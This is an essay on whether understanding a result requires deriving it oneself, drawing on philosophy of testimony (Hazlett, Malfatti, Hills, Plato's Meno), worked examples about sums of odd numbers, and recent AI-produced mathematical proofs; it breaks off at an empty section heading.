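# Does Understanding a Result Require Deriving It Yourself? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Value of AI-Assisted Problem Solving

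## What counts as understanding a result, and what counts as deriving it

To understand a result is to see why it holds. A result is a claim together with the reasons that establish it, such as a theorem and its proof or a working program and its design. Some people work the reasons out alone. Others read them in a textbook, hear them from a teacher, or take the claim on trust without looking at the reasons. Some hold that working a result out gives an understanding that nobody else can provide, while others hold that explanation, guided study and careful checking can provide the same understanding. The question is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. Avigad recounts in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) how Socrates questions a slave in the dialogue until the slave arrives at a theorem of geometry. Readers still disagree about whether the slave worked it out or Socrates in effect told him.

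Until recently, a person who had the solution to an open problem had usually either found it or learned it from someone who had. AI has changed that. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave an unsolved problem of Paul Erdős to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and got a correct proof from a single prompt. "I didn't know what the problem was," he says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had himself got stuck on the conjecture, found the raw output so poor that an expert had to sift through it to work out the argument. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in number theory (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used Lean, a proof assistant, which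 is a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. There was not yet a full exposition for human readers, which *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls an "understanding debt".

### Knowing that, knowing the proof is valid, and knowing why

A person can know that a theorem is true, know that a proof of it is valid, or understand why the theorem holds. Knowing that it is true takes only a trustworthy source. A proof is valid if every step follows, and establishing this is called verification, which a human reader or a proof assistant can do.

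Understanding is the hardest to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The example suggests a workable test, which is whether someone can explain a result, adapt it, and say what would change if an assumption changed. Philosophers call the mental act behind these abilities "grasping", which means seeing how the reasons and the conclusion are connected.

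The test works outside mathematics too. *AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) describes a model of molecular binding in which two different sets of rates predict the same amount bound at equilibrium, because that amount depends only on the ratio of the rates. A researcher who understands this knows that measurements at equilibrium will never distinguish the two sets, and that they need to measure earlier, while binding is still under way. They could not learn this from the two matching curves alone.

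The line is less clear in ordinary speech. Philosophers often discuss a case from Duncan Pritchard, in which someone knows that faulty wiring burned the house down but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard and others take this person to know why the house burned down without understanding why. Hazlett questions this in *Understanding and Testimony*, pointing out that the person could just as naturally say "I don't really know why", or say that they do understand why (it was the wiring) but don't get how the fire started. Hazlett is probably right about how people use the words. But whichever word we choose, the person still cannot say whether a circuit breaker would have saved the house.

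Mathematicians know especially well that a proof can be valid without being understood. *Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) starts from Henri Poincaré's observation that most people want to know more than whether each step of a proof is correct. They also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) gives an extreme example, Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. Checking the proof takes only elementary facts about sets, but many mathematicians who can check it easily still struggle to understand it.

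Avigad gives a gentler example by comparing two proofs of an old theorem. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, the theorem says, then so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 8² + 1². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearranges the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone with school algebra can verify it, but it doesn't show why the theorem is true or where ac − bd comes from. The other proof uses complex numbers a + bi, where i² = −1, and defines the norm of each as a² + b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also the norm of a complex number, and therefore a sum of two squares. The term ac − bd is the real part of (a + bi)(c + di). Both proofs are valid, but only the second leaves most readers feeling that they understand why the theorem is true.

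Hamami and Morris argue that the verifier misses the plan behind a proof. In their account, the author sets out to show one thing, decides to do so by showing two or three simpler things, and continues in this way until the steps need no further planning. Understanding the proof means recovering this plan, including the reasons for each decision. Their toy example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The proof treats even n and odd n separately, and a verifier can confirm each line of algebra without asking why anyone would split the problem that way. They compare a proof to a journey by air, in which the bus to the airport is one of the last things the traveller chooses and one of the first the traveller takes. To understand a proof, a reader must likewise follow the order in which it was planned, which can differ from the order in which a verifier checks its steps.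 The theory also makes sense of partial understanding, since a reader may have recovered some branches of the plan and not others.

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that proofs are valuable because they show why a claim is true, using results one already understands. But it concedes that knowing only that a theorem is true can still help in proving others.

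### Routes to a result

Understanding a result is defined here by what a person can do, and deriving it means finding the route to it oneself, without having been shown it. The two need separate definitions because if "understanding" simply meant what people who derive a result have, the definition would already settle whether understanding requires derivation.

Reconstructing means reproducing a derivation one has already seen, without looking at it. It is easy to mistake for deriving because the two can look identical on paper, but a student with a good memory can reconstruct a proof without understanding it. Hamami and Morris use "rational reconstruction" for something more demanding, in which readers reproduce every decision in the plan by their own reasoning. Verifying means confirming the steps of a solution while looking at it. Being told ranges from a bare "it equals n²" to an hour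 of patient explanation, all of which philosophers call testimony.

Deriving a result does not guarantee full understanding either. Hamami and Morris note that readers often understand a proof much better than its author did. Some of Euler's and Gauss's arguments in number theory anticipate group theory, and later mathematicians could see a plan in them that Euler and Gauss could not have seen. People also find proofs partly by luck.

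### Adding up the odd numbers

The sum of the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + (2n − 1), is always n². Four people might come to this fact as follows.

The listener hears the formula from a teacher, checks that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4², and can now say that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000. The check is some evidence for the formula, but not proof. Teaching notes from Marquette University continue the sums up to 36 and then add that "we may be wrong". That caution is fair, because a pattern can hold for several cases and then fail. When straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, one, two, three, four and five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, but six points divide it into at most 31, not 32.

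The checker receives a proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n², which ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) gives in a line. The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it is right for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so the formula is also right for n + 1. It therefore holds for every n. After confirming the algebra, the checker knows that the proof is valid but may still wonder why adding odd numbers gives squares.

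The viewer sees a picture. Below is a four-by-four square in which every position carries the number of the border it belongs to.

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. Each odd number is an L-shaped border that turns a square into the next larger square. Enlarging an n-by-n square takes n dots down the side, n along the bottom and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in total. ThatsMaths warns that a picture is not equivalent to a proof and can mislead. A viewer who only admires the four-by-four case understands no more than the listener. The viewer has to see that the border fits at every size.

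The finder gets only the question. In NRICH's *Adding Odd Numbers*, a classroom version of the problem, the learner adds up the first two, six and ten odd numbers, notices a pattern, and predicts the total for a hundred and then for n. The finder now has a claim but not the reasons for it, and so has not derived the result. Deriving it means finding the induction, the borders or one of several other routes. *Developing new picture proofs* (2023), for example, starts from all the whole numbers up to 2n, which add up to n(2n + 1), and takes away the even ones, which add up to n(n + 1), leaving n².

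If we change the problem to finding the sum of the first n even numbers, 2 + 4 + ... + 2n, the answer is n(n + 1).

The viewer is well placed. Each even number is one more than the matching odd number, so every border needs one extra dot, and the extra dots form a new column on the left:

```
1 1 2 3 4
2 2 2 3 4
3 3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4 4
```

The square has become a rectangle, n high and n + 1 wide. The viewer has found the new formula and can say why it holds. The viewer can also say that if the original sum starts at 3 instead of 1, the corner dot is missing and n odd numbers add up to (n + 1)² − 1.

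The checker can prove the formula n(n + 1) only once it is given, because induction needs a formula to check. The proof then consists of confirming that n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2). A checker can still move from verifying the original result to understanding it, without deriving it, by reading the 2n + 1 in the original proof as "n, and n again, and one for the corner" and recognizing that it describes the border.

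The listener has the least to go on. Still, a quick listener might notice that each even number is one more than the odd number before it, and add n to n² to get the sum of the first n even numbers. The listener supplies that insight, but the teacher's bare formula was still useful.

What a finder can do depends on what they discovered. A finder who noticed the borders can do whatever the viewer can. A finder who tabulated the totals, guessed n² and proved it by induction can sum the even numbers the same way, but may be no better able than the checker to say why a rectangle appears. So a person who derived the result can understand it less well than a person who was shown a good picture of it. On other problems, the finder who made a table has the advantage over the viewer. For 1 + 4 + 7 + ..., the borders no longer build a square, but making a table and looking for a pattern is as useful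 as before.

Changed problems are the best test of understanding, but they must be chosen with care. The sum of the even numbers doesn't test someone who learned the proof that subtracts the even numbers, because that proof already uses it. The four people are also invented, so experiments are needed to show how real learners do after listening, checking, viewing or finding.

### Three claims that travel under one name

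People who say that you have to derive a result to understand it may mean any of three things. The strong claim is that nobody understands a result without having derived it themselves. The causal claim is that deriving a result usually produces more understanding than the alternatives. The value claim is that deriving a result is valuable apart from any understanding it brings.

The strong claim is universal, so a single clear counterexample defeats it, and the viewer looks like one. The viewer did not find the borders, yet can explain the result, adapt it and say what follows if the 1 drops out. A defender can reply that the viewer derived the result on a small scale by seeing how each border fits. Hamami and Morris's theory lends this some support, since it requires readers to reproduce the author's decisions by their own reasoning. But reproducing a decision after seeing it is not the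 same as finding it. If successfully following an explanation always counts as deriving, the strong claim is true by definition and no longer gives anyone a reason to close the textbook. Some philosophers hold that testimony can transmit knowledge but not understanding, which is a related but different claim, because a learner might have to grasp a result personally without having to discover its derivation.

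The causal claim is about what usually happens, and only comparisons between people can settle it. A straightforward experiment would assign some learners to work a result out and others to study a solution, then give everyone new problems with no help. Even if those assigned to derive the result did better on average, this would not support the strong claim, because some of those who studied the solution may have understood it perfectly well. Researchers also cannot ensure that learners who attempt a derivation succeed. If half of them never find one, the experiment has measured the effect of trying, not of deriving. Shintani draws a related distinction for work done with AI, separating how well the task went with help, what usable product remains, and what the person can later explain or do. Evidence for one does not establish another. Price's proof was correct, and Lichtman and the mathematician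 Terence Tao have since drawn a new method from it, but neither fact shows what Price can do with a changed problem.

Test scores can't settle the value claim. If one person found the odd-number result and another read it, they might understand it equally well, and someone could still think the finder had done something worth doing. One argument for this draws on Pritchard, who holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that understanding is valuable because it is an achievement, which requires overcoming an obstacle or exercising significant ability. Critics answer that much understanding is easy. In one of their examples, I see at once that my tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged. The objection weakens Pritchard's claim about understanding but barely affects the value claim about deriving, because if achievement is what matters, the worth lies in overcoming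 the difficulty rather than in understanding. This argument also limits the value claim, since it gives a hard derivation worth of its own even when a clear textbook proof is available, but gives an easy one very little.

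## Whether understanding can be passed on by explanation

In Plato's *Meno*, a slave boy has to find the side of a square with twice the area of a given one. The given square has sides of two feet, so its area is four square feet and the new square needs eight. The boy first proposes doubling the side, which gives sixteen, and then tries three feet, which gives nine. He admits that he doesn't know. Socrates adds three more squares of the same size to make a square with sides of four feet, and cuts each of the four in half with a diagonal. The diagonals enclose a tilted square made up of four halves. Each half has an area of two, so the tilted square has an area of eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square.

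In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates denies that he is teaching the slave boy how to double a square. "I shall only ask him, and not teach him," he says in Jowett's translation on Elpenor, and he treats the boy's answers as a sign that the boy had the truth in him all along. But Socrates adds the extra squares and draws the diagonals, and the boy mostly says yes. The only answers the boy finds for himself are the two wrong ones. So the boy has not derived the result. He has checked each step of a route that Socrates showed him, one question at a time.

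Socrates doesn't think the boy understands the result yet. In the translation on Perseids, the boy's new opinions are "like a dream", and he will understand the result exactly only if someone keeps asking him the same questions in different forms. A good question would be how to halve a square instead of doubling it. Joining the midpoints of any square's sides gives a square of half the area, as the tilted square inside the big one already shows. If the boy saw this without prompting, he would understand the result pretty well, even though Socrates had drawn every line.

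Plato returns to the question in the *Theaetetus*, where a jury reaches the right verdict about a robbery after listening to a skilful speaker. Socrates denies that the jurors have *epistēmē*, which translators render as "knowledge" or "understanding", but his reason is unclear. As Lewis (2020) summarises the passage in *Knowledge and the Eyewitness*, the speaker cannot in a short time adequately teach what happened to people who weren't there. This suggests that a longer explanation would be enough. But Socrates also describes the robbery as something only an eyewitness could know, which implies that no explanation would be enough. Nawar notes that several commentators find a gross inconsistency here, and defends Plato against them. In any case, a proof is not much like a robbery, because people who missed the robbery have to rely on people who saw it, whereas anyone can still examine the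 reasons for a theorem.

Augustine goes further than Plato in *De Magistro*, a dialogue with his son Adeodatus. He argues that words teach nothing by themselves and at most prompt the listener to look. Parents, he says, don't send children to school to learn what the teacher thinks. When a teacher explains a subject, the pupils compare what they hear with a truth they see inwardly, which Augustine identifies with Christ. They credit the teacher only because they see this truth so soon after hearing the words.

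Later philosophers dropped the idea of an inner teacher but remained suspicious of second-hand learning. Descartes writes in the third of his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* that we could know all of other people's demonstrations by heart and still not be mathematicians if we couldn't solve problems ourselves. Locke complains in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us no more knowing, even when they are true.

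Kant drew the distinction most carefully. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he separates historical cognition, which a person takes from what others supply, from rational cognition, which a person draws from principles. Someone who has memorised Christian Wolff's system of philosophy has only the historical kind. If an opponent disputes one of Wolff's definitions, this person doesn't know where to get another, and Kant calls such a person a plaster cast of a living human being. Kant makes an exception for mathematics. What a pupil learns from a mathematics teacher can count as rational cognition, because the pupil can only take it from the same principles of reason as the teacher did. Locke's complaint doesn't rule this out, because he is describing people who borrow conclusions, and a pupil can borrow the reasons too and see that they are good.

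### Telling and explaining

The modern dispute is over pessimism about testimony, the view that testimony can transmit knowledge but not understanding. Hazlett regards this as the traditional view and optimism as a later reaction to it. Pessimists accept that I can come to know the date of a battle because a historian tells me, but deny that being told can also make me understand why one side won. Hazlett sets mathematical understanding aside, saying that it raises questions of its own, so the arguments need some care when we apply them to proofs.

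Whether an explanation passes on understanding depends a good deal on what the speaker does. Stephen Grimm describes a driver whose 1991 Volkswagen has dead gauges. A mechanic says that the cause is a bad ignition switch. The driver now knows the cause but has no idea how a switch could have that effect, so the case is similar to that of the faulty wiring that burned the house down. Hazlett continues the story in *Testimony, Understanding, and Art Criticism*. The driver says, "I still don't understand." The mechanic takes the switch out of the dashboard, explains that it turns on the car's electrical systems, traces the wire from it to the gauges, and points to the part that fails to move when the key turns. If all goes well, the driver now understands why the gauges are dead.

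Hazlett thinks pessimism draws much of its appeal from an "overly simple model of testimony", in which a speaker asserts something and a hearer believes it. Linda Zagzebski and Alison Hills, two of the leading pessimists, describe testimony this way. People who explain things, by contrast, use comparisons and gestures, ask questions, and take objections. Alfred Hitchcock explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that explodes, which is merely a surprise, with one that doesn't. One could define testimony to exclude explanations, but then pessimism would be true and uninteresting, since nobody thought bare assertions were much good at producing understanding.

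One of Zagzebski's arguments about testimony might seem to apply to explanations as well. She says that understanding is about how parts relate to one another and to a whole, and that we often represent such relations with maps, graphs and diagrams instead of sentences. If testimony can convey only sentences, it can't convey these other representations. Hazlett replies that speakers can use more than sentences. Hazlett knows exactly where Traverse City, Michigan, is but can communicate this only by pointing to a spot on one hand, which works because the lower part of the state is shaped like a mitten. A teacher can likewise convey why the odd numbers add up to a square by drawing each one as an L-shaped border around the previous square.

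### Nobody can grasp it for you

Zagzebski's better-known argument is that understanding requires grasping, which a speaker cannot do for a hearer because it is an act of the hearer's own mind. A speaker can therefore provide only the materials for understanding. Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017) quotes Zagzebski as allowing only one exception, that a good teacher "can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student acquires it.

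The first two steps are true, but they are also true of knowledge. As Hazlett points out, nobody can believe something for you either. If you tell me that our flight has a new gate, I still have to form the belief myself. Yet pessimists don't conclude that testimony can't transmit knowledge. So the need for the hearer to do something doesn't distinguish understanding from knowledge, and pessimists need to explain what is special about the act that understanding requires.

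Boyd concedes in his reply that grasping itself does not pass from speaker to hearer. But he argues that some explanations are so easy that taking in the words already involves grasping the connections. If you have played any video games and I tell you that in *Pong* you move the paddle to hit the square, you don't need a further step to put the pieces together. The same can happen with harder material if the hearer is well prepared. Suppose an experienced boxer hears that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that you have to counter the left instead of the right. The boxer already has a large network of connections and fits the new information into it.

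A shorter reply to the argument is to deny that grasping is anything more than knowing. Paulina Sliwa holds that understanding reduces to knowledge, and Greco asks why testimony can't transmit understanding if understanding is a kind of knowledge and testimony transmits knowledge. Boyd would welcome the conclusion that it can, but thinks this is too quick, because understanding could be a kind of knowledge that testimony can't transmit. Hazlett grants for the sake of argument that no amount of knowledge of facts is enough for understanding, but with a reservation. Suppose the driver knows that the switch is to blame, that the gauges would work again with a new switch, and that all gauges on this model get their power through the switch. The more such knowledge we add, the harder it is to imagine that the driver still doesn't understand.

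Some people who say that understanding can't come from others may be thinking of the moment when everything clicks, a feeling that a speaker can't transmit. Hazlett replies that this feeling results from understanding and isn't part of it. For example, a driver whose car lurches and strains has an "a-ha" feeling on realising that the parking brake is on, because the problem has become clear. In easier cases, people understand without feeling anything in particular.

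### Abilities and practice

Hills starts from what people who understand something can do, such as explain it in their own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. If understanding consists in such abilities, and a speaker can't transmit an ability by talking, then a speaker can't transmit understanding that way either. Malfatti (2019) illustrates the second premise in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* with advice about penalty kicks. You can listen carefully to the advice, understand all of it and trust it completely, and you still won't know how to score until you get off the bench and kick the ball. She goes on, however, to argue for a more generous view of testimony.

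Hazlett rejects the first premise, that understanding consists of abilities. You can explain why the climate is warming, and say what would have happened if people had burned less coal, because you understand why it is warming. These abilities come from the understanding, he argues, so they can't be what it consists of. Even if testimony can't transmit them, it might still transmit the understanding. Grimm accepts the premise, saying outright that understanding is an ability, but rejects the conclusion. Hazlett counts him among the optimists about whether testimony can transmit understanding.

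Who is right about this hardly matters here, because either way we test understanding by these abilities, and we can check whether people who have only listened to an explanation have them. For example, the driver who watched the mechanic can probably say that a cut wire would have stopped the gauges working too.

The second premise is also weaker than the penalty kick makes it look. Hazlett gives a counterexample from the chef Jacques Pépin. If you touch your thumb with your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels as firm as rare meat. Adding the middle finger gives you medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. Anyone who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time, because everyone can already compare two degrees of firmness. On Boyd's account, a speaker may not be able to give a hearer a brand-new skill in one conversation, but can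 give a hearer new information to which an old skill applies. One of Boyd's examples is a student who knows how to factor a binomial and learns from a teacher how to factor a trinomial.

Many abilities may still come only with practice, as Hills says. If so, lectures alone may not be enough to understand group theory. But students can practise a method without deriving it themselves, for example by using one from a textbook to work through twenty exercises.

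### Effort, and why explanations fail

In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (2020), Malfatti rejects three arguments for the standard view that it cannot, based on trust, grasping and effort. The argument from effort is that accepting a claim is easy, while understanding takes work that the hearer has to do. If the hearer does most of what produces the understanding, it seems wrong to say that it came from the speaker.

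Both halves of the comparison have exceptions. Understanding can be effortless, as with the unplugged tumble-dryer, and learning a plain fact from someone can be hard, as Hazlett and Boyd both stress. The hearer must have the concepts needed to form the belief, work out what the speaker means, and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere.

Boyd holds that how easy an explanation is depends on the hearer. An explanation that a novice can't follow may be easy for an expert, who can then gain understanding from it about as directly as anyone learns the time from a stranger. But he concedes that when a matter is difficult for a particular hearer, the speaker may only be able to lay the groundwork. This is a serious concession here, because most of the results people argue about are difficult. Hazlett doesn't make it, and holds that what counts is whether the hearer relies on the speaker,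 however hard the matter is.

Boyd also observes that experts can follow explanations easily because of years of earlier work. A defender of derivation could argue that this work has to include a lot of deriving, or later explanations won't be easy. That may be right, but it would be a causal claim about how people become experts, and an expert could still understand today's result by listening to a colleague.

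In *On Understanding and Testimony*, Malfatti (2019) offers an account of why even good explanations often fail. On this account, understanding a fact means fitting it into what you already believe. A fact can fail to fit because nothing you believe would have led you to expect it, because it contradicts something you believe, or because it is unconnected to your other beliefs. Learning a fact may only require adding one belief, but understanding it can require rearranging many others, and the speaker often doesn't know which ones.

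Malfatti discusses a mathematical case that a referee raised. A student learns that there are exactly as many even numbers as natural numbers. The standard proof pairs 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on, so that each natural number has one even partner and no even number is left over. The student can follow this and still be baffled, because the even numbers seem to leave out half of the natural numbers. The referee thought that such a student might understand the new fact perfectly well. Malfatti answers that understanding a proof is different from understanding the fact it proves, and that the more puzzled the student remains, the less they understand the fact. That seems right. The student still needs to give up the belief that a part must always be smaller than the whole, which holds for finite collections but fails for infinite ones. A good teacher would guess that this belief was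 causing the trouble and discuss it rather than go through the pairing again.

In another of Malfatti's examples, from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers, an angel tells Isaac Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton is devout and believes every word. But he understands gravity no better than before, because he lacks the concept of space-time and the mathematics he would need to do anything with what the angel told him. Pessimists can fairly use this case to argue that bare assertion doesn't pass on understanding, even when the source is infallible. But it doesn't support the idea that Newton has to discover general relativity for himself, since several years of lessons could teach him what he lacks.

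### Trust and seeing for oneself

Another worry is that trust gets in the way of understanding. I believe testimony because I trust the speaker, but when I understand something, I believe it because I see the reasons. It seems that the more I rely on the speaker, the less I can rely on the reasons, so "understanding on someone's word" would be a contradiction.

Hazlett replies that the two often go together, and offers three signs that a hearer is relying on a speaker. The hearer would give up the view on learning that the speaker wasn't credible, may refer challengers back to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if the view is wrong. The Volkswagen case has all three. The driver sees how the switch, the wire and the gauges are connected, but would drop the whole explanation if the mechanic turned out to be an impostor. Hazlett contrasts the driver with a second mechanic, who relies on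 the first only for the words "bad ignition switch" and works out the connection from long experience.

Malfatti (2021) describes a more extreme mixture in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*. A woman lies dead in a locked fourth-floor flat. Sherlock Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan climbed in through the window, killed her and left the same way. Watson sees how the theory accounts for the scene, but he has not compared it with any rival and trusts Holmes that it is the best explanation. Malfatti holds that Watson understands the death and that his understanding depends on Holmes's. She expects her opponents to find this the hardest part of her view to accept, because they think someone who understands should be able to say why the rival explanations fail. Their objection has some force, because Watson can say what would follow if the window had been too small for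 an orangutan, but not why Holmes ruled out a human burglar. He seems to understand part of the matter and take the rest on trust.

Mathematicians are in Watson's position all the time. A student learning the complex-number proof about sums of two squares may accept the rule for norms on a lecturer's word and still see clearly for themselves why the theorem follows from it.

Short proofs are different. Suppose a teacher draws the bordered square that shows why the odd numbers add up to n², and later turns out to be an impostor with no mathematical training. A pupil who has seen that the borders fit at every size still understands the result, and can answer challengers with the drawing instead of referring them to the teacher. By Hazlett's criteria this understanding is not testimonial, even though the pupil got it from an explanation and did not derive it. Pessimists and optimists disagree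 about whether such understanding counts as testimonial, which is a separate question from whether explanation can give it.

Others have tried to say what kind of trust understanding does involve. Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* suggests that people who help us to understand ask us to take a theory or a model seriously and see where it leads, rather than to believe them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* makes the related point that moral advice is suspect when the hearer simply defers to the speaker, but need not be when the two cooperate. For attentive students, a mathematics lecture is more like exploring a theory than deferring to a speaker. They have to trust the lecturer enough to go along with a strange definition for half an hour, and can judge at the end whether it was worth it.

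In a reply to Malfatti's 2020 article, Eric Gilbertson objects that Malfatti only rebuts arguments against the transmission of understanding and gives none in favour of it. He then constructs a stronger version of one of those arguments, which escapes Malfatti's objection, and finds that it fails too. The way it fails suggests to him that if understanding can't be transmitted, the nature of trust is not the reason. Gilbertson goes on to give a positive argument that understanding can be transmitted, but he also raises a further challenge to that view and thinks a puzzle remains about how understanding could be transmitted.

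### What the teacher contributes

Zagzebski's remark about teachers who recreate the right conditions suggests a fallback for pessimists. They can agree that pupils come to understand things in classrooms but deny that the teacher passes that understanding on. On this view, the teacher provides the conditions in which pupils develop understanding themselves.

Some cases fit that description. Malfatti retells a story about Werner Heisenberg, who was walking through a park in Copenhagen one night when he saw a man appear under a street lamp, vanish into the dark and reappear under the next lamp. The man obviously still existed between lamps, but Heisenberg wondered whether an electron might be nowhere between one interaction and the next, and went home to calculate. He may have needed to see the man to have the idea, but the man explained nothing to him, and Heisenberg did the derivation himself.

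In another of Malfatti's cases, Holmes announces that a dead woman had travelled to London from Cardiff no more than two or three hours earlier, and Watson asks why Cardiff. Holmes explains that her coat is damp, although London has had no rain. It is also damp under the collar, so she had turned the collar up against the wind, and the umbrella in her pocket is dry, so the wind was too strong to use it. The coat hasn't had time to dry, which limits how far she can have come. Within that distance, only Cardiff has had heavy rain and strong wind. Watson now has the conclusion, the evidence and the connections between them, all supplied by Holmes. It would be strange to say that Holmes merely created favourable conditions. Watson could also now say, without Holmes's help, which step would fail if the umbrella turned out to have been soaking wet.

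Malfatti concludes that Holmes deserves the credit for what Watson knows, because nothing Watson did contributed to it. This goes too far, since Watson had to follow the reasoning, and a duller assistant might have failed to. Holmes alone deserves credit for finding the explanation, but both men can understand it.

Pupils can also gain an understanding that their teacher lacks. Lilith, in Malfatti's paper on whether testimony can generate understanding, is a science teacher who privately believes that global warming is a natural process. She feels a duty to teach what most scientists think, so she studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, explains them well and can answer questions about what would happen if emissions fell. Her pupils believe her, and Malfatti argues that they come to understand why the planet is warming. Lilith does not, because she rejects the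 theory that explains it, although she understands the theory itself. If Malfatti is right, the pupils got their understanding from Lilith's explanation even though she had no such understanding to transmit. Nor does a speaker's understanding guarantee success, since students can learn nothing from a brilliant lecturer. Whether an explanation works depends on the explanation itself and on the listener.

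### If the pessimists are right

Suppose that the replies fail and testimony really can't transmit understanding. Would it follow that nobody understands a result without having derived it?

The pessimist has shown that nobody can do the grasping for someone else. The strong claim does not follow without a further premise, that nobody can grasp how reasons support a conclusion without having found those reasons. None of the arguments above supports that premise, and the pessimists' own remarks count against it. Zagzebski's good teacher sometimes succeeds, and the student then understands something that the teacher already knew how to explain. Hills includes following somebody else's explanation among the abilities she associates with understanding, which suggests that other people's explanations can help.

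The second mechanic illustrates the gap in a different way. Even a pessimist would not call this mechanic's understanding testimonial, since nobody explained the connection between the switch and the gauges. But somebody else diagnosed the fault and told the mechanic that the switch was bad.

A defender of the strong claim could again reply that these people have derived the result on a small scale. This is partly right, because explanations differ in how much they leave out. Holmes leaves out nothing that Watson needs. The first mechanic leaves a colleague to work out the link between a switch and some gauges. Hazlett also mentions a pupil who derives the proof for a problem after a mathematics teacher tells them the answer. Readers who find "the other case is similar" in a textbook have to derive that case themselves. But when the explanation is complete, as it is for Watson, the listener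 has nothing left to derive and understands the result no less well.

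## Whether having derived a result matters once you could derive it

Having derived a result is a fact about the past, while being able to derive it is a present ability that a person can gain or lose. Watson did not work out that the dead woman had come from Cardiff, and nothing he does later can change that. But with a year's practice on damp coats and dry umbrellas, he might learn to work out something similar, and after ten years without practice he might lose that ability again.

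People who talk about understanding often don't distinguish between having derived a result and being able to derive it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, says that to really understand a concept "you have to 'invent' it yourself in some capacity" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Read literally, this means that nobody understands a result without having derived it. But Chollet also describes understanding as creating and debugging your own mental models, which a student can do while using a textbook.

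People who have derived a result can lose the ability to derive it again, and others can gain that ability by reading the proof. A mathematician may be unable to prove a theorem from her own thesis thirty years later, while a student who read the thesis last month can prove it at the board and say which assumption could be dropped. According to the strong claim, the mathematician meets the requirement for understanding the theorem and the student doesn't, even though the student can better explain why the theorem holds.

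### Hills's six abilities

Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, reprints the full list of abilities in which Hills thinks understanding consists. To understand why something is so, you have to believe it and believe the right reason for it. In suitable circumstances you must also be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is so;
2. explain it in your own words;
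3. draw the conclusion from the reason;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
5. supply the reason when you have only the conclusion;
6. supply a similar reason when you have only a similar conclusion.

Morita shows how someone can know the reason for a fact and still lack these abilities. Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that ammonia molecules are polar because they are shaped like a pyramid. Polar molecules have a slightly negative side and a slightly positive one. She believes the book and so knows the cause, but she may have no idea whether water, whose molecules are bent, is polar too. If she saw that a molecule's lopsided shape stops the pulls of its bonds from cancelling out, she could tell that water is polar and that carbon dioxide, whose molecules are straight, is not.

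Nothing in Hills's list concerns how Alice acquired the abilities. She might have worked out the explanation about cancelling pulls alone, or a teacher might have drawn it for her. The abilities that involve similar cases come closest to deriving, because Alice has to reach a conclusion about water that nobody has shown her. But the result she is trying to understand is about ammonia. So, on Hills's list, people who understand a result must be able to derive some similar results, which is a much weaker requirement than having derived the result itself.

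Emily Sullivan objects that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, a detective knows that a client's wife is having an affair only because the detective can tell good sources from bad ones. Morita answers that the detective uses an ability to get the knowledge, whereas a person who comes to understand something gains an ability. Suppose a girl learns from a fire marshal that old 9-volt batteries burned down her house. She can recognize that a marshal is worth believing, but that ability doesn't let her work out whether smaller AA batteries would have started the fire, or whether tape across the terminals might have prevented it.

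The questions have to be hard enough to test understanding, though. A child who knows that her toy car moved because she pushed it can also say that it would have stayed put if she hadn't. Morita thinks this shows only that she has the concept of a cause. To find out whether she understands, we would have to ask something she couldn't answer just from knowing that the push moved the car, such as what would happen on a carpet.

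Morita concludes that we judge knowledge by how a person formed the belief, and understanding by what the person can now do. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, your house has burned down, and the street is full of people in fire officers' uniforms, all but one of them impostors. You happen to ask the real officer, who tells you that the wiring was faulty, and this fits with what you already know about wiring. Pritchard says that you understand why the house burned down but don't know why, because you could so easily have asked an impostor. Not everyone shares that intuition, but Morita argues that it wouldn't appeal to anyone unless people cared more about the origins of knowledge than about the origins of understanding. If that is right, the strong claim makes understanding depend on how a person acquired it, even though this matters less for understanding than for knowledge.

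### Could you get it back?

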